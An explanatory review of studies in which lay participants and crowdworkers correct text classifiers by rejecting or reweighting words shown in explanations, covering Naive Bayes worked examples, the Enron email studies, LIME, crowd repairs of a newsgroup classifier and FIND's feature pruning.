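# How well lay people correct text classifiers through explanations, and what giving feedback does to them

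## How a person corrects a text classifier through its explanations

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, favourable and unfavourable reviews, or emails about hockey and emails about baseball. It learns from training data, a collection of texts that people have already labelled, by finding words that go with each label. Some of those words have nothing to do with the category. If one enthusiast wrote a large share of the hockey emails, the classifier treats his name as strong evidence that an email is about hockey. Such a cue is called a *shortcut*. It goes with a label in the training data but is no reason for it, so a classifier that relies on it fails on other data.

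One remedy is to show people the words that counted most towards a prediction (here called an *explanation*) and let them say which should not have counted. In many experiments these people are *lay participants*, who have no training in machine learning, and researchers have tested whether their general knowledge of language and the world is enough. Some researchers have also studied how giving this feedback affects participants' frustration, their trust (usually measured as agreement with questionnaire statements about relying on the model) and their *perceived accuracy*, which is a participant's own estimate of how often the model is right.

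### Explanation, feedback, update

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveyed 15 studies of this kind in natural language processing (NLP) and described a common loop. The system presents an explanation, a person responds to it, and the developers or an automatic routine use the response to update the model. The loop can run once or many times. Repeating it lets people fix the worst faults first, but a series of repairs to single predictions can make the model worse overall.

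Ten of the 15 studies explained only single predictions, two explained only the model as a whole, and three did both. An overview of a complex model tends to be too coarse to show a rare fault, while going through single predictions takes a lot of time.

For a simple model, the explanation comes directly from the arithmetic. Complex models need a separate procedure, and *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best known one, LIME. LIME takes one text, makes thousands of copies with words deleted at random, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum of words to those outputs, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The few words with the largest weights are the explanation.

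People can give a text classifier two main kinds of feedback. *Label feedback* confirms or corrects the category of a text. *Word feedback* tells the model which words should count, or how much. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with an office worker, Alice, who gets a message about hockey from her colleague Bob. She can move it to the sports folder, but the program may then pick up on the sender instead of the topic. With word feedback, she can point to the topic directly.

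The update can take several forms:

- Changing the weights that the model gives to words. This is fast because it needs no retraining, but only models with readable weights allow it, and an adjustment prompted by one text has to suit all the others.
- Changing the training data, for instance by deleting a rejected word from every text and training again. This works with any model.
- Changing the training process, for instance by adding a penalty whenever the model leans on rejected words, or by switching off internal features that people judged irrelevant.

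Of the surveyed studies, four changed weights, eleven changed data and four changed the process, and some combined two of these approaches. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that tested which technique suits which task or model.

### Who takes part, and on what texts

Seven of the 15 studies recruited selected participants, who might or might not know machine learning. Three hired crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Four simulated the feedback without using people, and one did not report who gave the feedback. The early in-person studies had fewer than 100 participants each, but researchers could watch the participants closely. Crowdsourcing provides more participants, but their answers vary more in quality. Simulation is cheap but leaves out the errors, interruptions and irritation of real people.

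Thirteen of the 15 studies included text classification, mostly by topic or sentiment. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, citing Ghai and colleagues, explain that lay people can easily understand a list of keywords and say which belong, whereas tasks such as parsing or translation require linguistic knowledge. Some classification tasks are also unsuitable because people are generally poor at telling who wrote a text or whether a review is fake, so their corrections would help little. Kulesza and colleagues used documents about popular sports partly because many people could then take part in the study.

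Five of the surveyed studies used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from Usenet, an early internet discussion network. The UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999) describes it as 1,000 messages from each of 20 groups, including hockey, baseball, atheism and Christianity. The messages are typical Usenet posts, with headers, signatures and quoted passages from earlier messages.

The newsgroup messages are full of accidental cues. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a page in the documentation of the programming library scikit-learn, lists the ten words that counted most for the atheism group in a classifier trained on four of the groups. The list includes "atheists" and "god", but also "edu" and "caltech" (from university addresses), "writes" (from the line that introduces a quotation) and "keith". Stripping headers, signatures and quotations from the test messages lowered the classifier's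 F1 score (a measure of correctness between 0 and 1) from 0.88 to 0.77. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar problem in a classifier that separated atheism from Christianity. The word "Posting", which has no connection with either, appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the headers were removed, the classifier relied on the names of prolific posters instead.

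These faults are convenient for research on human correction because they are plentiful and people without training can see them. But they are also a little too easy. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that simple preprocessing would remove many of them. Success in correcting them may therefore not carry over to subtler faults.

### Naive Bayes, with a worked example

Five of the surveyed studies used a Naive Bayes classifier, which is simple enough to follow by hand. For each class c it estimates how probable each word w is:

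Pr(w|c) = (p_wc + F_wc) / (sum of p + sum of F)

F_wc is the number of times w occurs in the training texts of class c, and p_wc is a smoothing term, usually 1. The sums run over all the words in the vocabulary. Without smoothing, a single word that had never occurred in a class would make the whole text's probability zero for that class. To classify a text, the model multiplies the probabilities of its words by the share of training texts that belong to the class, and picks the class with the larger result. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent. With two classes, a word affects the classification only through the ratio of its two probabilities.

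In an invented example, the training data hold 20 hockey emails and 20 baseball emails of ten words each, which makes 200 word tokens per class. The vocabulary has 50 words, and smoothing adds 1 to every word count, so the denominator of every word probability is 200 + 50 = 250. A new email contains a frequent poster's name, "goal", "tonight" and seven words that are equally common in both classes. The first three have hockey-to-baseball ratios of 10, 5 and 2, which multiply to odds of 100 to 1 for hockey, a probability of 99%.

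| Word | Hockey count | Baseball count | Probability in hockey | Probability in baseball | Ratio | Odds for hockey without the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster's name | 9 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| "goal" | 4 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 5 | 20 to 1 |
| "tonight" | 3 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 2 | 50 to 1 |

In this example, deleting a word makes the classifier leave it out of the multiplication. Retraining without the word would also change the totals and shift every other ratio by up to 4%. This email stays in the hockey folder whichever word is deleted, but a deletion can change the folder of an email with less evidence.

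Deleting the poster's name can correct a mistake. If the same poster writes about baseball and uses "inning", which has counts of 0 in hockey and 3 in baseball, the ratios are 10 for the name and 1/4 for "inning", and the classifier wrongly chooses hockey at 2.5 to 1. Without the name, it chooses baseball at 4 to 1. "Goal" is a *plausible word*, one that a person would expect to indicate the label, and in these data it does. If it is deleted, the odds for an email with no other telling word fall from 5 to 1 in favor of hockey to even.

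"Tonight" is harder to judge. Few people would connect it with hockey more than with baseball, so a conscientious participant might well delete it. Yet it favours hockey by 2 to 1, based on four occurrences. Deleting it would make the classifier somewhat less accurate if that ratio holds in other emails, but would do no harm if the ratio is a coincidence. The participant cannot tell from the display which is the case.

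People can also make a word count for more or less by changing its smoothing term, p_wc, which need not be 1. Kulesza and colleagues built this into EluciDebug, a prototype email sorter in which people change the term by dragging a word's bar. In the invented example, raising the hockey term for "goal" from 1 to 6 raises its ratio from 5 to about 9.8. The same change would have less effect as training data accumulate. With ten times as many emails in the same proportions, it would raise the ratio only from 41 to about 46. EluciDebug therefore recalculates the smoothing term as new labels arrive, so that the person's adjustment keeps its relative weight.

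### Four yardsticks for a correction

*Precision and recall against known shortcuts* are the most direct measure. Suppose an explanation shows 20 words, of which 5 are shortcuts, and a participant marks 8 words for removal, including 4 of the shortcuts. Precision is the share of marked words that are shortcuts, 4/8 or 0.5. Recall is the share of shortcuts that the participant marked, 4/5 or 0.8. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A participant who marked all 20 words would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.25.

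However, somebody has to know the shortcuts beforehand, and *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), which proposes a way to test explanation methods, observes that usually nobody does. Researchers can instead plant their own shortcuts, which are artificial but known in advance. In one simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to product reviews. Each appeared in 10% of the training reviews in one class and 20% in the other, but in 10% of both classes in the test data.

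*Agreement with information gain* compares people's choices with a statistic. Information gain measures how much knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about the label. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, give the formula

IG = Σ P(c,t) log [ P(c,t) / (P(c) P(t)) ]

where the sum runs over both classes c and over t = 1 (word present) and t = 0 (word absent). They mixed the 20 words with the highest information gain with words from much lower down the ranking, and asked eight people which were relevant. For baseball against hockey, precision was 0.42 and recall 0.70. Over five classification problems the averages were 0.58 and 0.65. People therefore recognised most of the statistically useful words, but for the two sports more than half of what they picked had little statistical value. These were not quite lay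 participants: five of the eight were graduate students in computer science and two worked for an information technology company.

This yardstick can penalize participants for correct feedback. If no word occurs twice in the same invented email, the poster's name, which is a shortcut, has the highest information gain at 0.27 bits, compared with 0.11 for "goal" and 0.02 for "tonight". Information gain measures how strongly a word is associated with a label, whatever the reason for the association, so a participant who rightly rejects the name scores worse. A system that uses information gain to choose its initial vocabulary, as EluciDebug does, can include shortcuts for the same reason.

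*Change in held-out accuracy* evaluates the corrected model instead of the words, using unseen texts from the same source as the training data. *Change on a shifted test* uses texts from another source, where the training data's shortcuts no longer hold. Neither measure needs an answer key, but both depend on how well the model is updated as well as on the person's choices, so a good correction applied badly will look like a bad one.

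### Why a good correction can lower accuracy

Shortcuts learned from the training data also work on held-out texts, because those texts contain the same shortcuts. In the invented example, the classifier labels a held-out hockey email from the enthusiast correctly only because of his name, since no other word in it indicates the topic. Once the name is deleted, the classifier can only guess, so held-out accuracy falls. On another mailing list where his name never appears, the deletion doesn't affect accuracy, and on one where someone with the same name writes about baseball, it prevents mistakes.

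Ribeiro and colleagues used the atheism and Christianity groups to compare a classifier trained on the original messages with one trained on a version from which many of the accidental cues had been removed. The classifier trained on the original messages had higher held-out accuracy (94.0% versus 88.6%) but lower accuracy on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects (57.3% versus 69.0%). Anyone who judged by held-out accuracy alone would have kept the classifier that did worse on the new pages. Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, note more generally that standard evaluation does not easily expose accidental cues.

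Feedback on which words should count also helped more on a different kind of review than on held-out reviews of the same kind. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, used film reviews in which annotators had highlighted the passages that conveyed the verdict. The annotators were not responding to an explanation. With the highlights, a linear classifier's held-out accuracy went from 75.2% to 79.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference, and its accuracy on Yelp reviews went from 55.7% to 74.8%. For ELECTRA, a pretrained neural network, one way of using the highlights left held-out accuracy about level (93.2% without them, 91.8% with them) and raised accuracy on Yelp from 79.0% to 84.6%.

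The benefit did not extend to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Katakkar and colleagues suggest this is because annotators highlighted about 80% of the vocabulary in the inference task at least once, compared with about 21% in the film reviews. Advice about single words works only when a word means much the same thing from one text to the next, but in inference the same word can support opposite answers in different sentences.

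One study may therefore report a loss on held-out texts and another a gain on shifted texts for the same correction. Treating the shifted test as the true measure would be too simple, though. Khani and Liang (2020) proved in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature can increase error even when the genuine features fully determine the answer. This problem arises when a model has more features than training examples, as text classifiers often do.

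Their smallest example has two genuine features, a and b, and a target equal to 2a + 2b. The spurious feature s equals a + kb for some k. The only training case has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives s = 1 and a target of 2, so the model has no information about b. Training favours the smallest weights that fit. Without s, the model learns 2a and gives b no weight. With s, it learns a + s, which equals 2a + kb. If k is 1.5, b's effective weight is fairly close to the correct value of 2, so removing s makes predictions worse wherever b varies, but if k is −3, removing s makes them better.

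A poster's name could likewise stand in for hockey vocabulary too rare to appear in the training data. Khani and Liang also found that removing one spurious feature can make a model rely more on the remaining ones, and in their experiments on toxic comments, removing words for identity groups lowered average accuracy. A participant can therefore correctly identify a shortcut and have the system delete it, and the score can still drop on a shifted test, depending on which texts it contains.

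## What people say when they may correct a classifier in their own words

*Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), by Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues at Oregon State University, examined what corrections people would offer a text classifier if they could give feedback in any form. The researchers gave pens and 122 printed emails to 13 students with no computer science background. The emails came from the mailbox of one employee of the American energy company Enron, who had filed them in four folders: Personal, Resumé, Bankrupt and Enron News.

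Each student read 40 sorted examples and then worked through new emails in three 15-minute blocks, thinking aloud on video. Each email was printed with a predicted folder and an explanation. The student decided whether the folder was right and said or wrote on the page what would improve the prediction. The researchers described the program as an evolving "virtual email assistant", but the emails had already been sorted, so a student's feedback could not change later predictions.

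### Rules, keywords and similar emails

Each block used a different kind of explanation. The rule explanations came from Ripper, a program that learns if-then rules. One rule put emails from a colleague named Toni Graham in Resumé, and emails that matched no rule went to Enron News. The keyword explanations came from a Naive Bayes classifier and listed up to five words in the email that counted most for the folder, then up to five that counted most against it. The similarity explanations came from the same classifier and showed the training email whose removal would have lowered the folder's score most, with the important shared words outlined.

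Nine of the 13 students ranked the rules as easiest to understand, three chose the keywords and one the similar emails. In a short test, nearly all could use the rules or the keywords to work out where a new email would go, but only four could do so with the similar emails. Six students still preferred an explanation other than the rules. Some liked the similar-emails explanation because it opened with "Wow!" and read like conversation.

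The keyword lists worked well except for their second half, which listed words that counted against the chosen folder. One email in the Personal folder had "ill" (apparently "I'll" without its apostrophe), "love", "better", "things" and "god" in its favour, followed by a note that the program would be more certain if "keep", "find", "trader", "book" and "general" were not in the message. No student praised these second lists, and one asked, "If those words weren't in the message?" The students easily accepted that a word can point to a folder, but they had trouble with a word in the email that counted against the folder without changing the outcome.

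### What the students wanted changed

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) describe the same sessions more fully in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*. They divided the students' criticisms and suggestions into 331 items.

| Kind of correction | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words | 53% | Look for "changes" and "policy" in Enron News |
| Change a word's weight | 12% | Put "payroll" ahead of "year" |
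| Read the text differently | 10% | Treat forms of the same word as one |
| Combine words | 5% | Look for "w-2 form" as a unit |
| Use relations between emails or people | 4% | File a reply with the email it answers |
| Other, mostly changes to the learning method | 16% | Drop the rule that sends leftovers to Enron News |

Of the items, 36% relied on common sense, for example that "qualifications" suits a folder of job applications. Another 30% relied on knowledge of English, such as the difference between "resumé" and the verb "resume". Only 15% needed knowledge of Enron, for instance that Ken Lay was its chief executive. The rest were too vague to classify. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that the two learning programs could incorporate about half of the items without substantial new research. These were the changes to words, weights and combinations that relied on English or common sense.

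The type of explanation people saw influenced their feedback, even though they could give it in their own words. Keyword explanations prompted 69% of the suggestions about weights, and similarity explanations prompted 63% of those about combinations. The shares in the table would therefore probably change with a different mix of explanations.

The students disagreed with the predicted folder 28% of the time. Judged by the mailbox owner's filing, they were right in 22% of all cases and wrong in 6%. These figures measure how well the students corrected labels, not explanations. Nobody checked the 331 items one by one to see whether the words that students rejected were bad evidence, or whether the words they proposed were good evidence.

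Some complaints were about the display rather than the classifier. One student objected that "points" was the only keyword for an email, but the classifier had used every word in the email and the explanation had shown only the top shared words. Applying this feedback literally would have meant correcting a fault the classifier did not have.

The students did not object to every cue that was unrelated to content. One of them said of the Toni Graham rule, which uses the same kind of cue as the hockey enthusiast's name, "I think this is a really good filter." Graham's emails in the examples are about job postings and open positions, so the rule makes sense, but it would misfile anything else she wrote.

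### Feeding the corrections to the learner

For the 2009 paper, Stumpf and colleagues later applied the students' changes to words and weights to a Naive Bayes classifier. They kept only two folders, Personal and Enron News, with 50 training emails, 11 emails on which students had given feedback, and 371 test emails from the same mailbox. They compared the result with a classifier that learned from the students' folder corrections but not from their changes to words and weights.

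The first method turned the corrections into constraints. It dropped from the vocabulary any word a student had removed or marked down. Any word a student had added or marked up had to count in favour of the folder and predict it at least as well as the ten most predictive words the student had not chosen. On average, the classifier did worse with this method than with folder corrections alone, by 5% with feedback on keyword explanations and about 3% with feedback on similarity explanations.

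The researchers found several causes. Students tended to name the most obvious words, such as "enron" for Enron News, which the classifier had already learned. Some named too few words to change any of its decisions. In other cases the constraints forced the classifier's remaining settings to poor values.

The second method, *user co-training*, treated the student as another classifier. For each unsorted email and each folder, it counted how many of the student's words for that folder appeared in the email and multiplied the count by Naive Bayes's confidence in the folder. It then took the ten emails whose highest-scoring folder stood out most clearly and added them to the training data, labeled with that folder. With feedback on keyword explanations, accuracy rose for 11 of the 13 students, a statistically significant improvement. With feedback on similarity explanations, it rose for 7 of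 12, which was not significant. Ordinary co-training, which also learns from unsorted emails but ignores the students' words, did not help, so the words made a difference.

Averaged over the 13 students, accuracy was about 64% with folder corrections alone, 59% with keyword feedback applied as constraints, and 77% with keyword feedback applied through user co-training. A program that filed every email under Personal would have scored 76%, nearly as high as co-training, because 283 of the 371 test emails belonged there. User co-training mainly helped classifiers that had started badly. For one student, folder corrections alone gave 44%, while the same keywords gave 79% with co-training and 36% with constraints, so the gap between those two results came from the update method.

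### When a correction changes nothing, or everything

The students with the printouts never saw a correction take effect. *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues, 2008) reported the first live version, in which 43 students without computer science backgrounds sorted Enron mail for 40 minutes in a working email program. The program showed the top ten keywords behind each prediction, and students could add keywords, delete them or raise their weights. It then updated its predictions through a form of user co-training and highlighted in red every email whose predicted folder had changed.

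Thirty students had usable logs. For 60% of them, the classifier that used their keywords did better on 1,051 other emails than one that learned only from their folder choices. The effects ranged from a 47% loss to a 45% gain. Students who spent longer between filing one email and the next tended to do better.

In the questionnaires, 16 of the 43 students (37%) complained that the program learned too little from them. One wrote that "what I did frequently seemed to have little effect". But 12 students (28%) complained that a small change to one keyword could move most of the inbox to another folder. The researchers called this the "wall of red" and traced it to the small amount of training data. In one log, a classifier that had sorted many emails about computer systems correctly after 50 examples got almost all of them wrong after the 51st.

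Students in this study rated their frustration on a five-point scale, and the average was near the middle. Those who gave higher ratings were more likely to complain about how the program learned. However, Stumpf and colleagues grouped complaints about too little learning with complaints about too much, so the result does not separate frustration at corrections that were ignored from frustration at corrections that changed too much. The study also had no comparison group whose corrections the program followed more faithfully. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues later wrote in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (2011) that users had found it frustrating when the algorithm seemed to "disobey" them, but they were interpreting this earlier experience, not reporting a new measurement.

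*Fixing the Program My Computer Learned* (Kulesza, Wong and colleagues, 2009) has the closest record of what people do after an ineffective correction. The researchers observed 22 students, again without computer science backgrounds. The students worked in pairs with someone they already knew, because people explain themselves more readily to a partner than to a camera. Each of the 11 pairs had 40 minutes to sort an inbox of 50 Enron emails into five folders and improve the program's later predictions.

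The pairs could ask nine questions, such as why an email would go to one folder and not another, or why a word mattered to a folder. The program answered in text and, for three of the questions, also showed a bar for each word on a scale from "Required" to "Forbidden". Dragging a bar changed the word's weight, and the program immediately recalculated every prediction. Its version of Naive Bayes counted both the presence and the absence of each vocabulary word as evidence, unlike the version in the worked example above, which ignores words missing from an email. If nearly every email in a folder contained "Enron", an email without that word was less likely to belong there. The bars were meant to make this clear.

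Kulesza and colleagues went through the transcripts for *barriers*, moments when a pair did not know how to proceed or did not understand what had happened. Every pair met some, with an average of 29 per session and a range from 7 to 66. They fell into five types:

- choosing which word or email to change (41%)
- working out how a change would affect, or had affected, the other predictions (29%)
- deciding how to give feedback at all (14%)
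- deciding how far to move a bar, and in which direction (13%)
- making sense of the program's response (3%)

In the questionnaires, 16 of the 22 students said it was difficult to tell which words were important. It was difficult because the vocabulary contained thousands of words, and changing the weight of many of them had little or no effect on the prediction.

One pair made "resume" a required word for a folder, but the email stayed where it was. "Why didn't it change it? How about university?" one of them said. Trying another word was a common reaction. After a barrier of the second type, pairs next named a specific word to adjust in 31% of cases, proposed a more general remedy in 20%, and pointed out a misfiled email in 14%. These percentages also include cases where pairs were puzzled by changes that did happen, so they don't measure only reactions to feedback that had no effect. Still,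 they suggest that people mostly kept trying, which could affect the quality of their feedback. The pair above turned to "university", a weaker clue to a job application than "resume", only because "resume" had appeared to fail.

Persistence could also backfire. Some pairs trained the program on one folder at a time. As that folder filled up, the program learned its vocabulary well, but it had so few emails from the smaller folders that hardly any new email matched them. The program then predicted the large folder for much of the inbox, and word feedback on the small folders could make the problem worse.

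Kulesza and colleagues did not report frustration ratings for these sessions and mentioned frustration only when explaining their design. User co-training mixes a person's chosen weight with the classifier's own, so a bar might not stay where the person put it. They expected this to annoy people, so they used a plain Naive Bayes classifier that kept the chosen weight almost exactly. EluciDebug, the email sorter described above, grew out of this work.

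### Being drawn towards the program's answer

*Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) examined coding instead of email. Social scientists code a transcript by giving each segment a label, such as "Seeking Information". In the first study, nine psychology and human-computer interaction students corrected coded transcripts on paper. They believed that a computer had assigned the codes, but a researcher had assigned them and the team had then changed 30% at random.

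In their corrections, the students referred to whole segments and phrases such as "why does" as well as single words. They mentioned relationships between words or segments 44 times and chose a code by ruling out the others 34 times. They cited the presence of something as a reason about three times as often as its absence. Most later studies offer a list of words to keep or delete, which gives people no way to express much of this.

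Before seeing any explanations, almost all the students assumed the computer looked for single words. Afterwards, seven of the nine said it also used relationships between segments, and five mentioned combinations of words. The students still tended to treat a probability as a fixed rule. No classifier had produced the codes, so the study could not test whether the students understood a real one. It found that people readily accept the explanations they are given of how a program works.

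The second, much larger study used a working program called AutoCoder. Its 74 participants, students and local residents with no experience of machine learning, each tried two of the program's four versions for about half an hour apiece. All four versions showed the most influential words and let people delete them or add their own. A black dot marked each prediction that had just changed. The dot faded as later corrections left that prediction unchanged, so participants could see when their corrections were having no effect.

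One version added information about the program's logic, including words whose absence had affected its choice of code and how many segments each word might affect. Another added information about the program's output, with a pie chart of the probability of each code and a bar comparing how often the participant and the program used each code. A third version had both additions, and a fourth had neither.

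Only the version with the output information produced a significantly better classifier than learning from corrected codes alone. Its F1 score rose by 18% on average, though individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. Explanations involving absent words caused trouble again, and one participant called them "very confusing". On a standard workload questionnaire, people reported significantly more frustration, mental demand and effort with the version that added only logic. The versions differed in the information they showed on the screen. Some later experiments with rating scales instead varied whether the program followed people's corrections.

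Showing people the program's output had side effects. The bar comparing the codes made one participant want to teach the computer to use them equally often, and the participant suspected this had biased the answers. The pie chart may have drawn people towards the program's choices. One participant said, "If I was undecided, the pie would help me decide", and another, "I felt like I HAD to agree with the program." Feedback influenced in this way partly returns the program's own guesses to it as if they were independent evidence.

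An experiment outside text classification was better designed to examine this pull, known as *anchoring*. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from a short profile (age, education, occupation and so on) whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The model learned from their answers and selected the profiles for which its predictions were least certain. One group gave their judgement without seeing a prediction. A second saw the model's prediction first, and a third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that had counted most. Comparing the second and third groups separates the influence of the explanation from that of the prediction.

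Ghai and colleagues had each participant judge 20 profiles for a model trained on only two examples, which was barely better than chance, and 20 for a model trained on about 200. They found that explanations helped people adjust their trust to the model's quality and prompted them to give additional kinds of feedback. They also found anchoring, as well as frustration when the explanations exposed the model's poor reasoning, which is different from frustration at having a correction ignored. Anchoring is a particular hazard in this arrangement because people are asked about the cases where the model's prediction is least reliable.

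Close observation is good at finding problems of this sort, which a final accuracy score would hide, but it is much less suited to measuring how common they are. Apart from the income experiment, all these studies came from overlapping teams and relied mainly on students, and a count of 29 barriers in 40 minutes depends on the interface and on how much a pair talks. In the email studies, people were also sorting a stranger's mail. The students in the 2008 study chose the same folder as the original owner only 64% of the time, and some of those "errors" may have occurred only because the mail wasn't theirs.

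The accuracy results are also weak evidence on whether such corrections improve classifiers in general. They come from small training sets and vary widely from person to person, and none of the email or transcript studies planted a known shortcut or tested the corrected classifier on texts from another organisation. One of the students with the printouts dismissed "energy" as an especially bad, arbitrary keyword. At an energy company, the word might have been either an accident of the training data or a useful clue, and the study provided no way to tell which.

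## Crowdworkers asked to remove shortcut words

Ribeiro and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk correct a text classifier. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Unlike the researchers who used the Enron mail, Ribeiro and colleagues could test the corrections on texts from another source, their collection of 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity.

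### Choosing a classifier, then repairing one

In Ribeiro and colleagues' first task, workers only had to choose which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. One was trained on the original messages and the other on a version the researchers had cleaned. Each worker saw six messages with explanations from both classifiers side by side, and each explanation showed six words. With LIME explanations and messages selected to cover the most influential words, 89% of the workers picked the classifier trained on the cleaned messages. Most workers said they decided because one classifier clearly used more meaningful words. A classifier's reliance on shortcut words is easy to miss without explanations. In an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, participants looked at many mistakes on newsgroup messages and did not notice it.

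The second task was to repair the worse classifier. This was a support vector machine with a curved boundary between the two classes, so LIME had to estimate the word weights. The experiment ran as follows:

1. A selection procedure chose ten messages. It gave each word an importance score, the square root of its summed LIME weights over all the messages. It then repeatedly took the message whose top words added the most importance that earlier choices had not covered. A comparison version chose messages at random.
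2. Ten workers each saw ten messages, with ten words in each explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use.
3. The researchers removed each worker's marked words and trained the classifier again, which gave ten new classifiers.
4. Five workers inspected each of the ten, which gave 50 classifiers. In a final round, five workers inspected each of the 50, which gave 250.
5. The researchers tested the classifiers from every round on the web pages.

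The workers did not know that the web pages existed, so they had no score to aim for. But in a demonstration that Ribeiro and colleagues built the same year, users clicked on words to strike them out, then saw a leaderboard and their classifier's score on hidden texts.

According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's summary, accuracy on the web pages improved after every round, and more with selected messages than with random ones. The researchers who ran the experiment had raised it from 57.3% to 69.0% with their own cleaning, but an exact comparison is not possible because they published the workers' accuracy only as a graph, without figures for each round. They also knew the faults of the dataset and wrote search patterns that removed many cues at once, whereas a worker saw at most 100 words in a round. Workers spent 3.6 minutes on each round, so each of the 250 final classifiers took just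 under 11 minutes of human work.

### What the accuracy gain leaves open

Ribeiro and colleagues do not list the deleted words, but they report that over three rounds, workers deleted an average of 200 words per classifier with selected messages and 157 with random ones. Three rounds of ten messages with ten words each can show at most 300 different words, so workers given selected messages deleted, on average, at least two thirds of the different words they saw.

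Deleting so many words may well have been right for a classifier that relied on headers and posters' names, but it may also have removed many useful words, in which case the workers' precision was poor.

The gain on the web pages doesn't show how accurately workers chose words to remove. "Posting" was so common in the training messages that removing it alone could have helped a good deal, and that benefit could have hidden dozens of needless deletions of weak words. The share of shortcuts that workers found is equally uncertain, because nobody had a full list of the shortcuts in the messages and workers could not mark one that no explanation displayed. The experiment also did not compare the workers' deletions with random deletion of the same number of words, which would have shown how much their choices mattered.

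Of the 200 words, 174 were marked by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them. This agreement shows that the workers had similar ideas of which words look irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues go further and take it as a sign that the workers were converging on similar, correct models. But people would probably also agree on deleting "tonight" from the hockey classifier in the worked example, whether or not the word was useful.

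Later workers made up for earlier ones who had done badly, and the classifiers' scores became more alike from round to round. But workers in every round could only delete words. Someone in the second round could remove a name that the first worker had missed, but could not restore a useful word that the first worker had deleted. The convergence is therefore evidence that several rounds help against missed shortcuts, but it provides little evidence about needless deletions.

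### Ten workers judge a word cloud

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) asked crowdworkers about groups of phrases instead of single words. Their classifiers were convolutional neural networks, each with 30 hidden features, which are internal detectors that respond to phrases of two, three or four words. For each feature, the workers saw a word cloud of the training phrases that had activated it, with larger type for stronger activation. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". Ten workers said which class, if any, each cloud suggested, without seeing how the network used the feature.

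When the majority's answer did not match the class that a feature supported, the researchers switched the feature off and retrained the network's last layer.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues first checked whether these judgements separated useful features from useless ones. They trained networks on very little data, so that some features would be poor, and had workers rate each cloud. For restaurant reviews, workers chose from five options ranging from "mostly conveys positive sentiment" to "mostly conveys negative sentiment". Each answer scored between −2 and 2, depending on how well it matched the network's use of the feature. The researchers averaged the ten scores for each feature, divided the 30 features into three groups of ten and removed one group at a time. The results below are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of the classes.

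| Features removed | Restaurant reviews | Product categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten rated highest | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten rated lowest | 0.743 | 0.821 |

In both tasks, the higher workers had rated a group of features, the more removing it hurt the classifier. Workers were better at identifying features worth keeping than harmful ones. Removing the ten lowest-rated features slightly hurt the classifier on products and slightly helped it on reviews, a gain that was small compared with the variation between training runs.

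The same method worked less well with a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions. For the restaurant reviews, removing the ten highest-rated features left the score almost unchanged (0.799 before, 0.798 after), while removing the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds did not represent these features accurately. If so, the workers may have judged the clouds correctly but still given the wrong advice about the network.

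### Gender bias, names and children's ages

The next experiment was closer to a test with known shortcuts. One network classified short biographies as those of surgeons or nurses, and it tended to misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. Another detected abusive language and was trained on data in which harmless texts about women were often labeled abusive. The researchers firmly told the workers that gender-related terms should not count as evidence for either class.

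To measure bias, the researchers compared the share of false positives among texts that mention men, and among texts that mention women, with the overall share, then added the sizes of the two differences. They did the same for false negatives. Lower figures mean less bias. After the crowd voted, one annotator reviewed the clouds again under a stricter rule and rejected any feature whose prominent phrases contained a gendered word.

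| Task | Measure | Original | Crowd votes | One annotator, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | False-positive gap | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| | False-negative gap | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| | Macro F1 | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| Abusive or not | False-positive gap | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| | False-negative gap | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
| | Macro F1 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

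The crowd's votes reduced bias in classifying biographies but increased it in detecting abuse. They also increased it when the researchers tested the abuse classifier on Wikipedia comments. This contradicts a later survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, which says FIND works better on significant faults than on less obvious ones and gives gender bias in abusive-language detection as an example of a significant fault. FIND's own figures support the claim for the biographies, but for abuse they support it only with the stricter annotator.

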